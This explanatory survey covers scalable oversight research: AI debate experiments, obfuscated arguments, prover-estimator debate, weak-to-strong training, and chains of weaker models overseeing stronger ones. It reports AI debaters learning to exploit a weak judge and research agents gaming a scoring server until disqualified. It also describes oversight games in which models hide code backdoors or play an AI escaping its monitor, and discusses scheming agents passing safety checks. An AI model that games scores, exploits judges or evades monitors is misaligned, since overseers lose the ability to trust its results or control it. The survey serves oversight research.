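In amplification, the method behind the plan that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, a person breaks the whole question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer directly, which lets it take on harder subquestions in the next round. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that after many rounds, a single model imitates a tree of workers who hand tasks to one another.

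In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains AI on human feedback as usual but gives the raters AI assistants. For example, people might first train one assistant to summarise contracts and another to find contradictory clauses, since people can judge both tasks themselves. They would then use these assistants to help them rate a system that drafts whole contracts.

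Amplification needs a person, or a model that imitates one, to think of the right subquestions, while in a debate an opponent trying to win looks for them. Suppose the question is which of 1,000 holiday destinations is best, and the judge can compare any two. A debate needs only two statements, because the second debater wins by naming a better place than the first debater did. Splitting the question into pairwise comparisons takes 999 comparisons, arranged in about ten rounds like a knockout tournament.

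### Experiments in which the judge cannot see the text

Researchers testing debate need judges who know less than the debaters, and the easiest way to arrange that is to hide information from the judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 6,000 tokens. Only the debaters had read the story. Each debater argued for one of two answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges decided when to end the debate, and lost a small part of their score for every extra round.

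The study compared debate with what researchers call consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges, who could only have guessed without help, were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

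When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. The judges' mistakes in the sessions where humans did the arguing fit that explanation. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do more often.

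Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test with stronger AI debaters on the same kind of story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% unaided. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. The researchers also made the systems more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the single advisers were. The debater with the true answer gained more from the extra skill, which is the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

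The single adviser is a harsh comparison, however, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time, and developers don't normally deploy systems that do this. A judge who always accepted the answer of an adviser that was right 90% of the time would beat both debate scores. Michael and colleagues chose the design as a worst case of training on human feedback, and the results are most relevant to systems that might be misleading their users.

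Hiding the text also makes the task unusually suitable for debate. The judge has the skill to decide but lacks the facts, which a genuine quotation can supply. If a debater lies about what a character did, the opponent may quote the sentence that disproves it. Few disputes about a medical treatment or a proof can be settled by a quotation that anyone can understand. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) observes that most of the positive results for debate come from tasks that artificially hide information from the judge.

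### Experiments in which nothing is hidden

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judges answer directly, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate still tended to beat a single adviser that was wrong half the time. An experiment that compares debate only with such an adviser can therefore make debate look useful when the judge would have done as well alone.

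Two later experiments recorded what human judges believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to decide whether claims about it were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser. The adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Each participant judged several claims, so 448 sessions give less information than 448 separate participants would.

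Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent trial, with 507 people across all its conditions. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and each person judged one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

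| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Before or without help | After a debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The text | About 50% (guessing) | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The text | About 50% (guessing) | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The text | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reliable knowledge of the topic | 63% (debate), 61% (adviser) | 70% | 60% |
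| Carro and colleagues | Reliable knowledge of the topic | 41% (debate), 51% (adviser) | 58% | 49% |

The gains are much smaller when nothing is hidden. The 16-point rise reported by Carro and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems. The published percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser, and chance could easily produce the nine-point difference in final scores between groups that small. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would have been expected to raise its score to 50%, about half of the gain. Together with the similar result from Rahman and colleagues, the trial makes it likely that debate helps non-experts somewhat, but judges who are still wrong four times in ten provide only a weak safeguard.

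The most confident of those judgments were more reliable than the rest. Carro and colleagues pooled answers from the debate participants and those who later discussed the debate in groups. Overall, 61% of the answers were right, but among the 28% given with the highest confidence, 75% were right. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not raise accuracy further. A developer could therefore act on the confident answers and send the rest to someone better informed.

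AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outnumbered copy gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

The debaters in all these experiments were people or existing models, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train models on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did so. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made a model better at mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task.

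### Arguments that hide their own mistake

In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater always knew which half of the range contained the lie. But a real system might know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this kept happening in their debates about physics problems, which had human debaters and judges. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

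They had already found remedies for simpler tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning suited it. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The copy and the original have to give consistent answers, so leaving a meaning open becomes risky.

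Cross-examination doesn't help when neither side knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but finding them is vastly harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of the supporting claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

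A judge might see through that example, because proving that the quick test works is plainly easier than finding the factors. But there is a more general method. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can defend each assertion by splitting it in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and nobody knows which one is false.

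The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the two cases look much the same to the judge. In the physics debates, some honest arguments already had around 30 steps with less than half written out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

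Random checks don't solve this. Checking 100 of the 1,024 steps would find the false one only about 10% of the time. But some arguments may rest on so much separate evidence that the conclusion fails only if at least a tenth of the steps are wrong. If the conclusion of such an argument were false, 29 random checks would find a mistake about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are short or robust in this way, and that many important decisions are supported by neither kind. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write out reasons a layperson could check. The problem affects amplification too, since a system can split a question into parts it doesn't know how to answer.

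### Writing the whole argument out

One response, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to stop splitting the question repeatedly. In doubly-efficient debate, one system writes out every step of its argument in a form that a person could check. The other looks for a mistake and points to it, and people judge only that step. The honest side can win with reasonable computing power even if its opponent's is unlimited, and the number of human rulings doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

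This method requires a lot of writing. The system that rewrote the hospital's software would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method fails if the only argument that people can follow is too long for the system to write. Someone could also run an automatic checker over a fully written argument, so debate mainly saves human time here, not computing.

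One version of the method handles judgements on which people differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI system reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out any study that has a clear methodological flaw. When it leaves one out, it has to predict the share of human raters who would agree that the study has such a flaw, for example three quarters. If its opponent objects, raters judge the study, and the system wins if the actual share is close enough to its prediction.

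This works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to the human rulings. In the proof, a number K measures this sensitivity. If the probability of every ruling shifted by at most ε, the probability of the final answer would shift by at most Kε. The number of rulings needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol requires roughly 20 million rulings on the disputed step. The constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, and a practical version would have to accept less precision. For example, about 300 raters are enough to measure a share of 75% to within five percentage points.

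### Estimating where the mistake might be

Prover-estimator debate still splits claims into parts, but no one has to find the flaw any longer. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part up further. A person rules at the last step. The prover gains or loses in proportion to the size of the error in the estimate, depending on whether it predicted the error's direction correctly.

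In the argument with one false step hidden among 1,024, both sides can determine that the conclusion is false but cannot locate the mistake, so the estimator gives each half a 50% chance of being true. The prover must choose "too high" or "too low" for one of these estimates, and it can only guess. The same is true at each later split, so on average the prover gains nothing from obfuscation. If the prover's argument is sound and it can answer the parts correctly, low estimates are a mistake that it can exploit. It picks a part that the estimator rated unlikely to be true, and a person eventually confirms that the part is true. Rewards rise from round to round so that this final gain outweighs earlier losses.

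Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete successfully with a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does. For an honest prover to win, its argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

Suppose that 60 of 90 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 20%, even if their errors are correlated, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 60 steps is right only if every step is right. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the whole proof has less than a 5% chance of being right.

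The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it could make the method useless for much of what people want to check. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step.

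A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem and changed the definition of stability. Step-by-step proofs now qualify in principle, but they can require a lot of computing. If the prover keeps halving an argument of T steps, ρ is 2 and its guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks to about 1/(2T). The bound on the estimator's computing grows with the square of 2T. For 1,024 steps, that factor alone is about four million, so writing out the whole proof would take less work. The method saves effort where many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion and few are essential.

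Two further conditions are hard to confirm in practice. First, the estimator needs roughly the same knowledge as the prover, which is plausible if they are copies of one model. But Irving accepted in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could make arguments that its opponent couldn't defend against. Second, although enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can do this reliably even for three pieces of evidence.

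### When experts disagree about the parts

All these methods end with a human ruling on a small question. The engineer's version number has one right answer that anybody can look up, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that many other questions don't split into parts that are so easy to check. For example, someone assessing whether a new AI system is safe might have to decide how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system. Experts will disagree about this even though it is only one part of the assessment, and a mistake could invalidate everything that relies on the experiment.

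Asking raters for a percentage, as in the caffeine example, handles some of this disagreement. If a quarter of specialists apply a stricter standard, the system has to report that a quarter would object, and it can't win by claiming they all agree. But the system learns to predict what specialists think, and they may be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists would have given a very high percentage for the existence of the aether. When a reader asked what happens if people are systematically biased, Irving replied that this can make the result unsafe even before debate is involved, though some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias. He was particularly worried about research on AI safety, where people like to be optimistic about new schemes.

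Debate can even increase the harm from a judge's weaknesses. Suppose a sound argument has 100 steps, and a judge would wrongly reject two of them. She would make a mistake 2% of the time if the steps were picked at random, but a dishonest opponent who knows her habits will pick one of those two every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* allows for fallible judges by requiring two error rates in advance: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Those rates would have to come from tests where an opponent chooses the questions.

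Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. How much it helps depends on how the conclusion uses the disputed part. Suppose a conclusion is based on five findings, and experts accept four of them but divide 60 to 40 on the fifth. If any three findings are enough, everyone can accept the conclusion despite the dispute. If all five are necessary, experts will also divide 60 to 40 on the conclusion, but they now know which finding they disagree about and can look for a document, test or specialist to settle it.

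Splitting a question helps less when the parts are clear but experts disagree about how much weight each deserves. The psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies could probably have agreed on what each reply did and still disagreed about which was better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* suggests borrowing from mediation instead of making AI systems compete. A mediator might help show that two experts want different things, but someone still has to choose between those aims.

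Combining the parts can also produce a wrong answer when every ruling is right. Suppose ten experiments each look for signs that an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims, and each would miss them 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and none of them can detect anything, the chance that all ten miss is at least 10%. A judge could rule correctly on each experiment and still underestimate the chance that all ten miss by a factor of about a million, by treating them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no satisfactory way to handle this. A debater could raise the theory as a separate question, but only if it noticed that the experiments shared it, and the judge would then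 have to rule on the theory.

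## Weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones

Debate is meant to help one judge cope with a large capability gap. Another proposal is to cross the gap in stages. People check an AI system only slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, they have it check a slightly more capable system, which then checks the next, and so on, so no checker faces a large gap.

Bowkis and colleagues sketch how an AI company might run such a chain. The first system, Agent 0, must not be scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Copies of Agent 0 help the company's researchers gather evidence on whether Agent 1 is scheming. If there is good enough evidence that it isn't, the company puts Agent 1 to work, partly on gathering evidence about Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research at each stage. A mistake early in the chain can spread, because a scheming agent that passes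 its check then helps assess its successor.

### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such a chain is to hold. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and they give each player a rating like a chess player's. If the overseen system's rating is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

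1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 100 points lower than its opponent wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which reflect users' preferences. They assume that skill depends on general ability in three phases. Below some level of ability g₁, a player is hopeless and a little more ability makes no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line:

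skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁).

Here E₁ is the skill of a hopeless player, g is general ability, and α is how many points of skill each extra point of ability adds. Above g₂, skill stops rising because nobody can play any better.

A counting game showed all three phases. Two players count upwards, each saying between one and four numbers in turn, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who ends a turn on 16 can always reach 21 on the next, and by the same reasoning should aim to end earlier turns on 1, 6 and 11. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game. The programs' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

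The upper limit matters for oversight because a system that improves beyond it becomes no harder to oversee. Valsorda's check of the NIST seeds had such a limit, because no amount of intelligence would have let Claude make a wrong recipe reproduce the published seeds.

### How many links a chain should have

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and the overseer has a 300-point advantage because overseeing is the easier role. Then d in the formula is the gap in general ability minus 300. If that gap is 400 points, d is 100 and a single overseer succeeds 36% of the time.

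With one system in between, the chain has two links, each with a gap of 200, so d is −100. Each link succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With four links, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time. The table also includes results for other advantages.

| Links across a gap of 400 points | No advantage | Advantage of 300 points | Advantage of 800 points |
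|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 94% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 93% |

Adding links makes each one more reliable but also adds places where the chain can fail. With an advantage of 300 points, an overseer as capable as the system it checks still fails 15% of the time. A chain of ten links would hold only 13% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is best when the overseer has no advantage. When the advantage is very large, the best number of links approaches the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

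Even the best chain in the table fails 6% of the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US safety standard for nuclear reactors, which limits the frequency of core damage to less than one in 10,000 per year. The overseers would need an advantage of about 1,920 points for a two-link chain across the same gap to fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

These calculations assume that the links fail independently. If the two links in the 300-point example always failed together, the chain would hold 64% of the time instead of 41%, and if they never failed together, it would hold 28% of the time. For a given reliability per link, shared weaknesses can therefore help a chain, because one failure is enough to break it and failures that coincide break it less often. They hurt a panel of AI judges, which relies on each member catching what the others miss. Engels and colleagues also assume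 independence when they multiply the links' chances of success. They tested only single checks, and they acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors worse or milder.

The model also assumes that a successful check produces a trustworthy system. But when an overseer catches a system cheating, that shows only that the company shouldn't use it. Someone still has to build an honest system of the same ability to serve as the next link.

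### Success rates in four games

Engels and colleagues estimated real advantages and slopes by having about fifteen language models play both roles in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, a second plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

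The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of links for each game.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the overseen faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, the overseen hardly change | 9.4% |

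Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore barely better than guessing. The team's shorter account, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, notes that success falls quickly towards zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, though in debate it would fall only to the 50% expected from guessing.

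These success rates are extrapolated from fitted lines rather than measured directly. The models listed in the shorter account have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, while the estimates are for a gap of 400. This matters most for Backdoor Code. In the games played, even the strongest models beat the weakest overseers no more than about half the time. The estimated 10.0% success rate for overseers is much lower than those results because the line for the overseen systems is steep and Engels and colleagues assume that it never levels off. Stronger models won more often because they more often produced a fault that worked, not because their faults were harder to spot. That advantage should run out once nearly every attempt works.

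Other features of the games could make the estimates too optimistic. The researchers instructed the models to deceive but did not train them to, and a model trained to deceive would probably win more often. The faults in Backdoor Code were simpler than real ones, and often obvious to people. The estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often any of them would work. They suggest that oversight works better in tasks where the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system it oversees does.

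Part of an overseer's advantage can come from reading a system's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is becoming less dependable, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

In a chain of overseers, each system would have to train the next, stronger one as well as inspect it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an experiment to study this. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels examples and a strong model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system that outperforms them.

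The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the strong model is no more accurate than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it is as accurate as it would have been with correct labels.

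A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model if the labeling mistakes are random. Suppose the weak model labels which of two replies people prefer and gets a random 30% of the pairs wrong. The true rule still fits its labels best, and a strong model that already has a good sense of what people like can learn that rule and ignore the errors. But if the weak model usually goes wrong by choosing the longer reply, the strong model may learn to prefer longer replies. People's mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks are also systematic.

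### AI agents take up the problem

In 2026 AI agents made rapid progress on weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a very small language model to teach one with about eight times as many parameters. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The team then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it. The copies ran their own experiments, shared results on a forum, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, they recovered 97% of the gap.

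One of the agents' methods, which recovered 75% of the gap, uses the strong model's internal representations to find similar training examples, then checks whether the weak model gave them the same label. The strong model then trains only on the half of the examples whose labels do best on this and a few other tests. This should remove many scattered mistakes, but it would probably keep a mistake that the weak model makes on a whole group of similar examples, because the wrong labels would agree with one another.

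The 97% may overstate how well the methods work, because the agents could ask for as many scores as they liked and may have partly fitted their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are a better indication. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, the latter about twice what the researchers' own methods had recovered. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect this was partly because of how they obtained predictions from the model.

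The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of scores the agents could request stopped this behaviour only when the limit was as low as around ten requests over hundreds of hours of work.

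Anthropic chose this problem because progress on it can be measured with a single objective score, which most alignment research lacks. Calculating that score requires correct labels, both to test the strong model and to find out how well it could have done. If people were the weak teachers and the strong model outperformed them, nobody would have those labels. The experiment therefore shows that agents can do alignment research quickly when they have a reliable measure of what works, but not whether they can do it when people have to judge the results.

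Anthropic hopes to reach those harder tasks indirectly. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many fields, developers could use them to train agents to judge fuzzy work, such as planning a research project. But nobody could calculate a score for the fuzzy work to confirm that a method still worked there. It might not, since the second-best method failed in coding.

A follow-up study applied the same approach to ten faults in models' behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception and flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the agents' best training methods significantly reduced the targeted faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not carry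 over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. It adds that the tests only approximate how a model behaves in use, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, oversight fails because a system deliberately gets past its overseer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a chain of agents can also fail when every agent is honest and no single finding is wrong. At each stage, the agents and researchers have to combine many findings into an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming. If the findings share an assumption, people can easily become far too confident in that estimate.

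In their example, Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, the theory that a language model learns to play many characters and further training selects one of them. If the theory doesn't predict the successor's behavior well, none of the ten papers provides strong evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues don't put numbers on the example, but suppose researchers start by giving a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes. A scheming agent passes each test a third of the time if the theory is right, and passes them all if it is wrong. Every paper correctly states that the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong. A scheming agent would therefore pass any one test about 37% of the time.

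The new agent passes all ten tests. A reader who multiplies the ten results together concludes that the chance of scheming is about one in 91,000. The correct figure is about one in 81, or 1.2%, because all ten papers are subject to the same 5% doubt about the theory they are based on, and the reader has treated it as ten independent doubts. Ten more papers based on that theory would leave the estimate at about 1.2%, while one equally strong test that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to 0.4%.

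Assumptions like this can come from the agents' common training, biases that human reviewers share, or the methods and concepts of a whole field. Some of the overlap is easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's inner workings, but other overlap may go unnoticed.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that comparing the findings two at a time isn't enough either. Suppose three tests all fail a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time exactly one fails, with each equally likely to be the one. Each test then fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent tests would. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would if they were independent.

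The pattern can also change from one agent to the next. Several papers might all leave out an ability because no existing system has it. Their conclusions could hold for Agent 5 but all fail for Agent 6 if it gains that ability. A good record at earlier links is therefore weaker evidence about later links than it seems.

Human research and forecasting have the same problem. Engineers who write safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, sometimes map which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think such maps might help here, but a map can include only the assumptions that somebody has identified. The problem also depends on how much evidence an assessment needs, and a single decisive experiment would avoid it altogether. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people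 would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the new studies' score. People could check a few studies much more carefully than thousands. But if the original papers all relied on a mistaken theory, new studies that relied on it too would still score well, so the score would not reveal the mistake.
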